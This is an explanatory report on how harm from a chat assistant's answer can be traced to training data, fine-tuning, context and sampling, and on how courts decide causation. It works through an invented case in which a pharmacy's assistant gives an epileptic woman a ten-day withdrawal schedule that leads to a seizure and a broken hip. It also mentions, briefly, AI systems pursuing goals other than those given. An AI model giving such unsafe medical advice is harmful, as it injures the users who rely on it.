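# Tracing harm from a language model's output back to its causes, and proving causation in law

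## The steps from training data to an injury

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly calculating which word is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models, as do many of the assistants on airline, bank and pharmacy websites. When someone acts on an assistant's answer and comes to harm, a court or an insurer may have to decide whether the answer caused the harm and who must pay for it. Computer scientists have methods for tracing an answer back to the text a model learned from, the numbers inside the model and the instructions it received. To decide whether one person's conduct caused another's injury, and what to do when nobody can prove that it did, courts apply legal rules that are mostly much older than computers.

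This report applies these methods and rules to an invented case. A woman with epilepsy, free of seizures for two years, wants to come off her medicine. She asks the chat assistant on her pharmacy's website how to stop. It gives her a schedule that brings the dose to zero in ten days, which is far too fast. For most antiseizure medicines, NICE's *Principles of treatment, safety, monitoring and withdrawal*, part of the epilepsy guideline for doctors in England, recommends a gradual reduction under an agreed plan, typically over at least three months. The woman follows the assistant's schedule, and on the eighth day she has a seizure, falls and breaks her hip.

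### How the answer comes about

The answer starts with an enormous amount of text that the developer, the firm that trains the model, gathers from across the internet. The developer then filters the text to remove duplicates, private material and dangerous content, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. A forum post in which somebody recalls quitting epilepsy tablets in a week may well survive the filtering, since it is neither abusive nor obviously dangerous and may even be true.

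The next step is pre-training, which *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes for engineers. The model receives a passage and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that turn a prompt into an output, to reduce the error in its prediction. This cycle repeats over billions or trillions of examples. GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind much of the early research, had 175 billion parameters.

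*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes a model's parameters as a lossy and biased compression of the training text. Models do reproduce some passages word for word, but most answers recombine patterns from many sources. The forum post, like the other texts in the collection, shifted a great many parameters by tiny amounts, so an investigator cannot look it up at any one location in the model.

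The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. People write good answers for the model to imitate, or they rank its answers so that more training favours the kind they prefer. Fine-tuning takes little computation but changes the model's answers a lot. For GPT-3, Türkoğlu reports, pre-training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a measure of total computation), while training on the written answers took 4.9 and training on the rankings took 60. Yet the people who judged the answers preferred those of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The amount of computation used in a stage of training is therefore a poor guide to how much that stage contributed to a particular answer.

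Another firm can fine-tune the model again for a particular trade. Lin stresses that fine-tuning changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge, rather than adding a removable filter. Firms can also add filters as separate software. In DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, refusals on political topics came partly from the parameters and partly from filters on the company's servers. Outsiders could start to separate the two because DeepSeek had published the parameters. When a firm keeps its parameters secret, outsiders cannot easily tell whether training or a missing filter led an assistant to answer a question it should have refused.

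The deployer, the firm that builds a service on the model, is often a different company from the developer. It writes standing instructions that the customer normally never sees, and it may connect the assistant to a collection of documents. When a question arrives, software searches the collection and gives the model the passages it finds. Those passages, the instructions, the conversation and any tool results make up the context, which is everything the model receives before it answers. Documents in the context can affect the answer more than anything in the parameters. Türkoğlu recounts a small test in which a model answered questions about world leaders with the help of Wikipedia. With an index from 2016, it got 70% of the 2016 leaders right and only 4% of the 2018 leaders. Swapping the index changed the answers without retraining the part of the system that wrote them.

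Then the user types a prompt. From the whole context the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one token, adds it to the text, and the calculation runs again. If *c* is the context and *x₁* to *xₙ* are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the complete answer is a product:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Sampling is the random draw that picks each token. Engineers can make the draw more or less varied, or remove it by always taking the most probable token. When the draw is random, the same question can produce different answers. Because each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, one draw can determine much of what follows. For example, if "reduce the dose over ten" continues with "days" instead of "weeks", the rest of the schedule has to fit into ten days.

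At this point nobody has come to any harm. The woman still has to read the answer, believe it and take fewer tablets.

### The contributors

At least seven people or things had a part in what happened to her.

| Contributor | Part in the invented case | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | Described coming off epilepsy medicine within days | The people who wrote them |
| Developer | Chose the training text; trained, tested and released the model | The developer |
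| Fine-tuning firm | Trained the model further on pharmacy conversations, favouring direct answers over refusals | The fine-tuning firm |
| Pharmacy | Offered the assistant to customers and left out an instruction to send questions about stopping medicines to a pharmacist | The pharmacy |
| Retrieved leaflet | Set out a short reduction schedule for a different medicine | Its publisher, and the pharmacy that put it in the collection |
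| Chance | Picked "days" where "weeks" was also likely | Nobody, though a firm chose the sampling settings |
| The woman | Asked the question and followed the schedule without seeing a doctor | Herself |

Real supply chains look much like this. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which sets out how English law applies to new technology, issued a legal statement on AI harms in July 2026. According to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, the statement lists participants from data providers and foundation model developers (the firms that train general-purpose models) through application developers and hosting suppliers to users and affected third parties. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language models, adds the professional who interprets an output before anyone relies on it. Nobody filled that role in the invented case. A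 pharmacist who read the schedule would probably have stopped it, so the decision to let answers go straight to customers is one of the pharmacy's contributions to the injury.

Chaturvedi and colleagues also point out that no participant sees the whole system. The pharmacy knows its own instructions but has probably never seen the training data. The developer has that data but may not know about the leaflet, and the woman has only the answer on her screen. Firms also keep updating parameters, instructions and document collections after release, so the assistant that an expert examines a month later may differ from the one she used.

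### Three questions

Discussions of such cases often fail to separate three questions that need different evidence: what caused the model to produce the words, whether the words caused the injury, and who should be held responsible for it.

A model's words result from its training data, its parameters, the context and random sampling, but engineers may not find a neat explanation for a particular output. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) considers a health chatbot that responds to a neutral question with dangerous misinformation. Hilbert can trace the causal chain through the model's tendency to make things up and the decision to deploy it in a high-risk setting, but not to a specific parameter or configuration choice.

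Whether the assistant's words caused the injury depends mostly on the woman and her illness. She might have stopped her tablets overnight even if the assistant had refused to help, and she might have had the seizure even if she had kept taking them. There is little doubt that withdrawal can bring on seizures, since hospitals deliberately reduce medicine to record them before surgery. *Safety and efficacy of rapid withdrawal of anti-seizure medication* notes that earlier studies found the practice effective but linked it to more clustered and severe seizures. But people who keep taking their medicine also have seizures. *The sense of stopping migraine prophylaxis* cites a Medical Research Council study of 1,013 patients in which, after two years, seizures had returned in 41% of those who withdrew and 22% of those who did not.

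Those figures compare stopping the medication with continuing it. The assistant's advice was wrong about the speed of withdrawal, and the figures are of little use for comparing a ten-day schedule with a three-month one. Hospital data do not provide that comparison either. In *Comparison of Acute Withdrawal and Slow Taper of Antiseizure Medications*, 96% of patients had a seizure within 72 hours after an abrupt withdrawal and 83% after a slower one. But the patients on the slower taper spent about five days in hospital on average, so their taper was far shorter than three months, and people under observation for seizures are a poor comparison for someone who has had none for two years. The timing of her seizure is probably stronger evidence. A seizure on the eighth day of a ten-day withdrawal points to the withdrawal much more strongly than one a year later would.

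Courts can sometimes decide who is legally responsible for the injury without knowing much about how the model produced the words. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, as Lin recounts, a tribunal held an airline liable for misinformation from its chatbot because the airline operated the service, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible. Cases against developers looked harder at first. In Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), Peter Henderson imagined a terrorist group that repurposed a model for recruitment, and expected the developer to argue that the group's fine-tuning or elaborate prompting had broken the causal link. That argument is much weaker against the woman, who defeated no safeguard and only asked a pharmacy's assistant an ordinary question about medicine. By 2026, Hilbert described American courts reaching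 AI companies by several legal routes.

Hilbert has his own three-part division into attribution, causation and apportionment. By attribution he means asking whether a party's conduct was its own intentional act, and how blameworthy it was. The term can be confused with training data attribution, which in computer science means estimating how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behaviour.

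### Negligence, and causes that are not culprits

When no contract settles who bears a loss, the claimant often sues in negligence, the branch of law that deals with careless harm. She has to prove four things. First, the defendant owed her a legal duty to take reasonable care not to injure her. Second, the defendant breached that duty by acting less carefully than a reasonable person would have. Third, the breach was a cause of the harm, which courts usually test by asking whether the harm would have happened without the breach. Fourth, she suffered damage, a loss of a kind that the law compensates, such as a broken hip.

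Some scholars count five elements because "cause" covers two separate ideas, according to the University of British Columbia's UBC Wiki. Factual causation concerns whether the conduct contributed to the harm. Proximate cause is a legal limit on which of the resulting harms a defendant must answer for. Steenson (2023) notes that the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts prefers the term "scope of liability". Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a summary of the Taskforce's document, expects the usual requirements of English law to apply easily in many AI cases.

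Causation is only one element of a claim, so a person or thing can be a cause of the injury without being legally liable for it. Suppose an investigator could prove that a single forum post led the model to say ten days. The man who wrote it was describing his own experience to strangers, years before the pharmacy had an assistant, and it is hard to see what duty he owed this woman or how he breached it. The leaflet may have been accurate about the medicine it covered. The random draw also made a difference, but it cannot be sued. Neither can the assistant, at least in England, where AI has no legal personality and so cannot itself be liable, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm commenting on the Taskforce's draft. The woman's decision to follow the schedule was also a cause, since the injury would not have happened without it, but that alone does not make her careless.

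The randomness of a model's output does not excuse the firms either. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides, which the developer shaped without choosing which side would land up. On his account, it is enough for liability that deliberate decisions made that category of output a foreseeable risk, even if nobody intended the particular output. He also holds that every output traces back to human choices in an unbroken chain. That may be right, but the same is true of almost any manufactured thing, and it does not help a court decide which of the choices behind the ten-day schedule mattered.

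Someone can also be at fault without having caused the harm. The pharmacy was careless to leave out the instruction about stopping medicines, but if the model would have produced the same schedule with the instruction in place, the omission made no difference to the woman's injury.

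## What courts mean by cause

A court would decide whether the pharmacy's missing instruction contributed to the woman's injury by imagining the same events with the instruction in place. If she would not have broken her hip in that case, the omission was a factual cause. Lawyers call this the but-for test, because the harm would not have happened but for the conduct. It is the general rule in section 26 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a summary of American injury law on which many courts rely. The court removes only the careless part of the conduct, so in the imagined events the assistant is still on the website and answers with the instruction in its context.

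A jury applied the test in *Doull v. Foster*, which the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court decided on appeal in 2021. Laura Doull complained of shortness of breath three times in the spring of 2011, and a nurse practitioner attributed it to asthma and allergies. Doull had blood clots in her lungs, and she died in 2015 of the disease that followed. A lung specialist testified for the defence that the disease had probably been developing for months, and that a diagnosis that spring would not have changed the outcome. The jury found that the nurse had carelessly missed the clots but that her carelessness had not caused the death, so the family lost.

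The test excludes carelessness that made no difference, but many causes can pass it. According to the institute's comments, conduct passes if the harm would not have happened without it, whether the other causes were innocent or wrongful, known or unknown. The fine-tuning, the leaflet, the random draw of "days" and the woman's own decision could all be but-for causes of the same broken hip.

### Two causes that are each enough

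The but-for test fails when the harm is overdetermined, meaning that each of several causes was enough to produce it. In the standard example, from *Anderson*, a 1920 Minnesota railway case, two fires merge and burn down a house. If either fire would have destroyed the house without the other, neither is a but-for cause, so under the test a railway that carelessly started one of them pays nothing. *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (Wright, 2001) adds a 1902 Massachusetts case in which two motorcycles roared past a wagon, one on each side, and the horse bolted. Either motorcycle might have been enough to frighten it.

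Something similar could happen to the woman with epilepsy. Suppose that on the evening she consulted the assistant, a friend who used to be a nurse also told her that ten days was plenty, and that either recommendation alone would have persuaded her. Without the assistant, she would still have followed her friend's advice. Under the but-for test, the pharmacy would escape liability because somebody else happened to give the same bad advice.

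Section 27 of the Restatement, as reproduced by Open Casebook, treats each act in such cases as a factual cause if it would have caused the harm at the same time without the others. Sebok (2024) explains that the rule applies whether both causes are wrongful or only one is. The pharmacy's carelessness would therefore count as a cause even if the friend had done nothing wrong.

The Massachusetts court called these cases exceedingly rare. They may be less rare with chat assistants, because people often look for advice in more than one place, and a model that learned a bad schedule from the internet is likely to give the same schedule as other sources a patient reads there.

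Some harms have so many contributors that no single one is necessary or sufficient. English courts faced this problem in insurance claims over the Covid-19 closures of 2020. One policy covered business interruption following a case of a notifiable disease within 25 miles. The trial judges recognised that in a widespread outbreak a business could hardly show that the local cases had changed the authorities' response, as the UK Supreme Court recounts in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (2021). The Supreme Court borrowed an example from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, described in *The law of causation*, in which twenty people push a bus over a cliff although fewer could have done it. No one person's push made the difference, but it would be strange to conclude that nobody pushed the bus over.

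### The NESS test

Richard Wright's NESS test handles both the merging fires and the bus. The letters stand for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition *c* contributed to a harm *e* if there was a set of conditions *S* such that:

- every condition in *S*, including *c*, actually existed;
- *S* was sufficient for *e*;
- *S* without *c* was not sufficient for *e*.

Each fire passes the test. The set for one fire contains that fire, oxygen, dry fuel along its route and a house still standing, but not the other fire. Without that fire, the rest of the set would not burn the house down. The third condition excludes irrelevant facts. As Wright points out, without this condition a pink ribbon in the hair of the person who lit the fire could count as a cause, because a sufficient set remains sufficient when the ribbon is added.

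Wright's harder example is *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a New York case from the early 1900s in which 26 mill owners each discharged a little sewage into a creek. The combined stench made a landowner's property useless, though one mill's discharge would have done no harm. Suppose it took 15 equal discharges to ruin the property. Any mill can then be grouped with 14 others to form a set that is sufficient to cause the harm, but would not be sufficient without that mill. Each mill is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set, and the court held all of them responsible.

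Forum posts about stopping epilepsy medicine are like the sewage. If forty posts described quitting within days, and the model would have learned the pattern from any twenty-five of them, no single post was a but-for cause of the ten-day schedule, but each was a NESS cause. Real training has no such clear threshold, and it would be difficult to establish which sets of posts were sufficient.

The test also separates causes that worked together from causes that arrived too late. If one fire burns the house down before the other gets there, only the earlier fire caused the loss. Wright calls the late fire a pre-empted condition. Suppose the woman had already started her friend's ten-day schedule when she opened the chat, and the assistant's answer did not change how she took her tablets. The answer did not contribute to her injury, even though it would have been enough to harm her if she had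 not already been following the schedule.

Duplication can be hard to tell from pre-emption inside a model. Suppose the leaflet and the parameters would each have led to a ten-day schedule. If the model copied the leaflet, the leaflet may have pre-empted what the model had learned in training. If both raised the probability of "days", they were duplicate causes, like the merging fires. An investigator who removes each in turn will see the same answer both times, so will also need evidence about how the model used them.

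Wright developed the test from *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They drew on David Hume, who held that judgments about particular causes rest on general regularities, and on John Stuart Mill, who added that several different sets of conditions may each be enough for the same result. Honoré's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also called *Causation in the Law* (2005), reports an objection that the test needs reliable generalisations, which exist mostly for inorganic physical processes, such as a house burning down. Disease is less regular, and human decisions are less regular still. This matters a great deal for advice, because nobody knows a general law for which combinations of advice are sufficient to make a patient stop taking her tablets.

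That objection seems right about proof, but it does not support the but-for test, because predicting what the woman would have done without the assistant also requires generalising about how people like her behave. Honoré suggests how a court might think about advice. People often act on several reasons at once, and we may know that together they persuaded someone without knowing whether she would have decided differently if one had been missing.

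Wright concedes that jurors cannot apply the full test. He proposes telling them that conduct contributed to an injury if it was necessary for the injury, or sufficient independently of competing causes, or part, "no matter how minimal", of a completed story of how the injury came about. Stapleton instead imagines removing the competing factors one at a time until the factor under investigation makes a difference. If the friend's advice is removed, the woman still follows the schedule. If the assistant's advice is then removed as well, she does not, so the assistant played a part. Wright objects that this method depends on removing the right factors in the right order, and that it gives too much weight to necessity. In *Causation*, Wright and Puppe (2016) again defended NESS against the but-for test, which they describe as dominant in philosophy, law and economics.

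### California's substantial factor

In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), the Supreme Court of California replaced the state's "proximate cause" jury instruction with a less technical one, which asks whether the conduct was a substantial factor in bringing about the harm. Damechie Mitchell, a twelve-year-old who could not swim, had drowned in 1985 after a friend took him into deep water and their paddleboard tipped over. A jury found that the friend's family had been negligent but that their negligence was not a "proximate cause" of the death. The court held that this wording had probably misled the jurors, citing an experiment in which 23% of the subjects misunderstood "proximate cause", some of them as "approximate cause".

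The court preferred the phrase "substantial factor" for two main reasons. It includes the but-for test, since conduct that had nothing to do with an injury can hardly be a substantial factor in it, and it also works when each of several causes was sufficient to produce the injury on its own. The court quoted a well-known treatise for a further use of the phrase, which is to exclude trivial contributions, such as a lighted match thrown into a forest fire. But it warned that defence lawyers had turned the word "substantial" into an extra requirement by arguing that a clear but-for cause was too small to matter.

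Wright finds the phrase uninformative, because jurors have to know what a cause is before they can decide whether something was a substantial one. He also points out that the family's negligence was an ordinary but-for cause of the drowning, which was not overdetermined. The defence lawyer had suggested that the parents could not recover if the boy's inability to swim was a but-for cause of his death. This misuses the test, since a death can have many but-for causes. A pharmacy could make the same mistaken argument by blaming the woman's epilepsy.

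Under California's current jury instruction, Justia's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2003), conduct is a substantial factor in causing harm if a reasonable person would consider it to have contributed to the harm. The contribution must be more than remote or trivial, but the conduct need not be the only cause. Judges may add that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. That sentence brings back the but-for test, which fails when each of two causes was enough to produce the harm, so judges would have to omit it if the friend and the assistant had each been persuasive enough on their own.

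In *Doull*, by contrast, Massachusetts's highest court stopped using "substantial factor", even for multiple sufficient causes, because the phrase had confused people and blurred the line between factual and legal causation. Tory Weigand, a lawyer for the defendants in that case, had written an article urging restraint in replacing "but for" whenever a case has several causes or defendants. Part of the confusion arose because courts used "substantial factor" for two different problems. The Petrie-Flom Center notes that they applied it to the merging fires and also to poisoning cases in which the difficulty was a lack of proof.

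Applied to versions of the epilepsy case, the tests give these results:

| Possible cause | But-for | Section 27 | NESS | Substantial factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's answer, when nothing else would have persuaded her | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes |
| The answer, when her friend's advice was also enough | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The answer, when she was already following her friend's schedule | No | No | No | No |
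| One of forty similar forum posts | No | Unclear from its wording | Yes | Probably too trivial |

### How sure a court must be

The claimant normally has to prove that factual causation is more likely than not. This standard is called the preponderance of the evidence or, among English lawyers, the balance of probabilities. A doctor who thinks there is a 60% chance that the fast withdrawal brought on the seizure may therefore be a useful witness, although a medical journal would require much stronger evidence to publish a finding.

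In cases about drugs, chemicals and disease, courts often separate general causation, which means that a substance can cause the disease, from specific causation, which means that it caused this claimant's disease. The American Law Institute describes the division as a way of organising the evidence, not as two extra things every claimant must prove. It arose because much of the evidence comes from studies of groups. A study may find more disease among people who took a drug than among those who did not, but it cannot show which of the people who became ill would have stayed well without the drug.

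General causation is easy to prove in the epilepsy case, since stopping the medicine can bring on seizures. It would be much harder to prove in a claim that long conversations with a chatbot drove somebody to suicide. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* gives this as an example of the harms now alleged against AI developers. The parties could dispute whether such conversations raise the risk of suicide at all. To decide whether an association in a group study is causal, epidemiologists weigh it against considerations called the Hill guidelines. The institute stresses that this takes judgment and that no algorithm can do it.

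Courts have found a way to get from group studies to individuals. If exposed people develop a disease more than twice as often as unexposed people, more than half of the cases among the exposed are extra cases, and a jury may infer that the exposure more likely than not caused the claimant's. When *R* is the rate among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed, the extra cases make up this fraction of the total:

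(R − 1) / R

At *R* = 2 the fraction is one half. The Medical Research Council's two-year figures were 41% for patients who stopped their medicine and 22% for those who did not, so *R* is about 1.9 and the fraction is about 46%. On these figures alone, the woman would narrowly fail to prove that stopping her medicine caused her seizure.

She has better evidence than that. The institute considers a strict requirement of doubled risk usually inappropriate, because facts about the individual can raise or lower the probability. Her seizure came on the eighth day. If the seizures among patients who stayed on their medicine had been spread evenly over the two years, about 3 in 1,000 of those patients would have had one in any ten-day period. A fast withdrawal would more than double the risk if it raised that figure to just over 6 in 1,000. The comparison with a careful withdrawal also favours her,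 because on an even three-month schedule she would still have been taking about nine-tenths of her dose that day. On the slower schedule she might still have had a seizure at a later date, but it would not have caused this fall.

An expert would then look for other explanations, such as an infection or a night without sleep. The institute calls this differential etiology. Ruling out known causes makes the remaining candidate more likely, but it helps little when most cases of a disease have no known cause. When an acute reaction follows soon after exposure and has a good biological explanation, the evidence can sometimes be so persuasive that courts don't require the claimant to prove general causation separately.

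A judge may still be uneasy about relying on a percentage alone. Wright and Puppe interpret the standard of proof as generally requiring a warranted belief, and a 51% figure from a study of other people gives little reason to believe anything about one particular woman. The time of her seizure and her medical history concern her directly, so they are more valuable than a slightly higher percentage from another group study.

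### Harm within the risk

Factual causation alone would make people answerable for far too much. Honoré gives the example of a doctor who carelessly fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive. The child conceived as a result grows up and murders somebody. The doctor's carelessness is a but-for cause of the death, but nobody thinks the doctor should be liable for it.

Courts therefore also require proximate cause. Under the Massachusetts court's test, the injury must fall "within the scope of the foreseeable risk arising from the negligent conduct". A judge has to ask which risks made the conduct careless. Leaving out the pharmacy's instruction was careless because a customer might stop a medicine unsafely, and an epileptic customer who does so may have a seizure and fall, as this customer did. If instead the assistant's long answer had made her miss her bus, and the next bus had crashed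 with her on it, the answer would be a but-for cause of her injuries. It would not be a proximate cause, because the risk of a bus crash is not what made leaving out the instruction careless.

The outcome can depend on how broadly a court describes the risk. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, considers AI systems that pursue goals other than the ones people gave them. Experts widely foresee this happening but can seldom predict the particular failure. Lior wants courts to describe the risk in general terms, since companies could otherwise escape liability by pointing out that nobody predicted the details. Her worry is reasonable, but a description can also be too general. If the relevant risk is merely that AI may cause harm, every harm from AI falls within it, and it no longer limits liability. The pharmacy's case doesn't require a broad description, because unsafe advice about stopping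 medicine is a specific and familiar danger.

Scholars disagree about whether this limit has anything to do with causation. Wright treats factual causation as an empirical matter and the extent of liability as a separate judgment about responsibility. Hart and Honoré saw more continuity between the two. According to Lipton's summary of their view in *Causation Outside the Law* (1992), courts rely on distinctions people already make in everyday judgments about causes. People tend to pick out abnormal events and deliberate human choices as causes, and Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support for both tendencies in experimental psychology. On Hart and Honoré's account, the woman's own choice could affect whether we call the pharmacy's conduct a cause at all. Wright would ask instead whether her choice should relieve the pharmacy of responsibility.

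German civil law reaches similar results with a different test. Conduct must be a necessary condition of the harm and also an adequate cause, meaning that it significantly increased the objective probability of the kind of harm that followed. The physiologist Johannes von Kries proposed this idea in 1886. In one of Honoré's examples, someone wrongfully delays a traveller, who has to take a later plane and dies when it crashes. The delay was necessary for her death but did not make a crash noticeably more likely, so it is not an adequate cause. In another example, someone blocks a path and forces a walker onto a dangerous route beside a canal, where he falls in. The obstruction raised the risk of falling into the water, so it is an adequate cause.

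A ten-day withdrawal makes a seizure more likely, so the pharmacy's conduct would probably pass this test as well. German lawyers increasingly supplement the adequacy test by asking what harm a legal rule was meant to prevent. If the law requires fences around machines to keep workers' hands out, a worker made ill by the noise cannot base a claim on the missing fence, even if a fence would have muffled the sound.

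### What a claimant need not prove

A claimant does not have to explain every step by which the defendant's conduct produced the harm. The institute's notes quote a scholar as saying that scientists may know a good deal about whether a substance causes cancer but very little about how. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), the Supreme Court of California held that a claimant with asbestos-related cancer need not prove that a particular company's fibres were among those that started the cancer. The claimant need only show, in reasonable medical probability, that exposure to the company's products was a substantial factor in contributing to the risk of developing cancer.

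By the same reasoning, the woman should not have to identify the parameters that led to the word "days". If an expert runs the assistant a thousand times with the pharmacy's missing instruction and a thousand times without it, a large difference in its answers could be good evidence even if nobody can explain the calculations in between. Calling its model a black box is therefore not enough for a firm to defeat the claim. The claimant still has to connect the harm to something the firm did carelessly, which may be difficult without any account of the mechanism.

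A plaintiff does not have to find a single cause. In one of the institute's examples, asbestos multiplies a man's risk of lung cancer by 5, smoking multiplies it by 12, and the two together multiply it by 60. If the effects only added up, the combined risk would be 16 times the ordinary risk. Most of the cancers among people with both exposures therefore result from the combination, and a jury may find that both were causes. A chat assistant's bad answer and a patient's trusting nature could combine in a similar way, though nobody has comparable figures.

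She also does not have to give each cause a percentage. Factual causation is a yes-or-no question, though California excludes trivial causes. In another of the institute's examples, a laboratory worker falls ill after exposure to two toxic chemicals, each in a different manufacturer's solvent. Neither chemical alone raised her risk enough to support a finding of causation, but together they did, so each manufacturer could be liable. A developer or pharmacy could likewise be liable even if its contribution was well below half.

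Courts use percentages to divide responsibility after they have settled causation. If the man in the asbestos example was not at fault for smoking, his smoking does not reduce what the asbestos company owes him, even though it more than doubled his risk compared with asbestos alone. If he was negligent to smoke, the court divides liability between him and the company by comparing their responsibility. So if a method attributes 30% of a model's answer to one set of documents, it does not follow that their publisher owes 30% of the damages.

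## Testing a cause by asking what would have happened otherwise

The but-for test requires a court to decide what would have happened if one thing had been different. A statement of this kind is called a counterfactual. Nobody can check a counterfactual by observation, because the woman cannot live through the same week twice. But computer scientists and statisticians have found ways to calculate an answer from a description of how the events depended on one another. The answer is a probability, which a court can compare with its standard of more likely than not.

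### Structural causal models

The description takes the form of a structural causal model, a set of variables and the equations that connect them. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, separates variables whose values the equations determine from background conditions, whose values come from outside the model. A simple model of the epilepsy case looks like this:

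- *I* is 1 if the pharmacy's instruction was in the context, and 0 if not.
- *A* = f(*I*, *U₁*) is 1 if the answer contained the ten-day schedule. The background condition *U₁* covers the random draw and the wording of her question.
- *B* = g(*A*, *U₂*) is 1 if she came off her medicine in ten days. *U₂* covers her own plans and other people's advice.
- *H* = h(*B*, *U₃*) is 1 if she had the seizure. *U₃* covers her susceptibility.

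Each equation works in one direction. A different answer could change how she takes her tablets, but how she takes them cannot affect an answer she has already received.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a procedure for answering counterfactual questions with such a model. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) treats these three steps as the definition of a counterfactual:

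1. **Abduction:** infer the background conditions from what actually happened.
2. **Action:** set one variable to a different value, ignoring the equation that normally determines it.
3. **Prediction:** recompute the remaining variables with the inferred background conditions.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 patients like the woman would have a seizure on the ten-day schedule, that 5 of those 20 would also have one on a slow schedule, and that nobody would have one only on the slow schedule. The woman followed the ten-day schedule and had a seizure, so she must be one of the 20. On the slow schedule, 15 of those 20 would have stayed well, so the probability that she would have stayed well is 15/20, or 0.75.

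An ordinary forecast leaves out abduction, so it would put her risk on the slow schedule at 5%, the rate for all 100 patients. The counterfactual risk is 25%, because her seizure is evidence that she is more susceptible than most. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) draws the same distinction for software that predicts traffic. To find out what would have happened if a car had acted differently, the software has to keep the other road users moving as they really did. If it is given only the earlier video and the new action, it makes an ordinary forecast.

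According to *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails* (2025), abduction is also the hardest step to compute because it means working backwards from results to the conditions that produced them. It depends on the observations revealing enough about those conditions. One seizure, for example, gives some information about a patient's susceptibility but leaves much unknown.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

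Changing one variable and recomputing gives a but-for answer, which fails when a harm is overdetermined. Joseph Halpern and Pearl published a broader definition of an actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. The analyst may hold some other facts fixed while changing the suspected cause. In the 2015 version, *X* = *x* is an actual cause of a harm *φ*, in a model *M* with background conditions *u*, if it meets three conditions:

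- **AC1:** (*M*, *u*) ⊨ *X* = *x* and (*M*, *u*) ⊨ *φ*. The suspected cause and the harm both happened.
- **AC2:** There are a set of variables *W*, with actual values *w*, and an alternative value *x′* such that (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x′*, *W* ← *w*] ¬*φ*. If we change *X* and hold *W* at its actual values, the harm does not happen.
- **AC3:** *X* is minimal. No smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

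The symbol ⊨ means that a statement is true in the model, the arrow sets a variable to a value, and ¬ means "not". *X* can be one variable or several. If *W* is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so every but-for cause also satisfies AC2.

In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Her throw is not a but-for cause, since Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle anyway. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. No fact we could hold fixed makes the outcome depend on Billy's throw, so his throw is not a cause. By the same reasoning, the assistant's answer is not a cause if the woman was already following her friend's schedule when she opened the chat.

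The answer is only part of a cause when it and the friend's advice were each enough to persuade the woman. If we remove the answer and hold the friend's advice fixed, she still follows the schedule, so the answer alone fails AC2. If we remove both, she does not follow it, so the two together are the cause. The 2001 and 2005 versions count the answer as a cause by itself, because they also let the analyst suppose that the friend said nothing. This difference need not matter to a court, since Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in the newer version.

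The choice of variables is a bigger problem. Halpern shows this with a forest fire that lightning and an arsonist's match would each have started, and the same reasoning applies to the two pieces of advice. An expert might add a variable that records whether the friend alone persuaded the woman. The friend did not, since the assistant persuaded her too. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the assistant's answer, nothing in the model persuades her, so the answer becomes a full cause and the friend's advice is no longer even part of one. An expert who instead added a variable recording whether the assistant alone persuaded her would get the opposite result.

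Halpern considers this an advantage, because the variables express what the analyst cares about. But in a lawsuit, each side would have a reason to choose variables that favour it, so a judge should ask why an expert included some and left out others.

Despite these differences, the definition often agrees with Wright's NESS test. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) gave conditions under which an earlier version of the definition matches a version of that test. Those conditions held in every example that he and Pearl had considered. He also concluded that equations alone do not capture causation, and added a theory of what normally happens.

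### The probability of necessity

The Halpern-Pearl definition gives a yes or no for a model whose background conditions are known. A court seldom knows them, so it needs a probability. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred:

PN = P(*Y* would be false if *X* were false | *X* is true and *Y* is true)

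If *p₁* is the rate of harm with the cause and *p₀* the rate without it, then under two assumptions:

PN = (*p₁* − *p₀*) / *p₁*

For the 100 patients, this is (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.20 = 0.75, the same answer as the three steps gave.

The formula assumes no confounding, meaning that no other factor affects both people's chance of being exposed and their chance of suffering the harm. Tian and Pearl show how badly the formula can mislead with an invented lawsuit over the death of Mr. A, who had chosen to take a painkiller. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 people assigned the drug died, as did 14 of every 1,000 assigned no drug. The formula gives 0.125, which suggests that the drug probably did not kill him.

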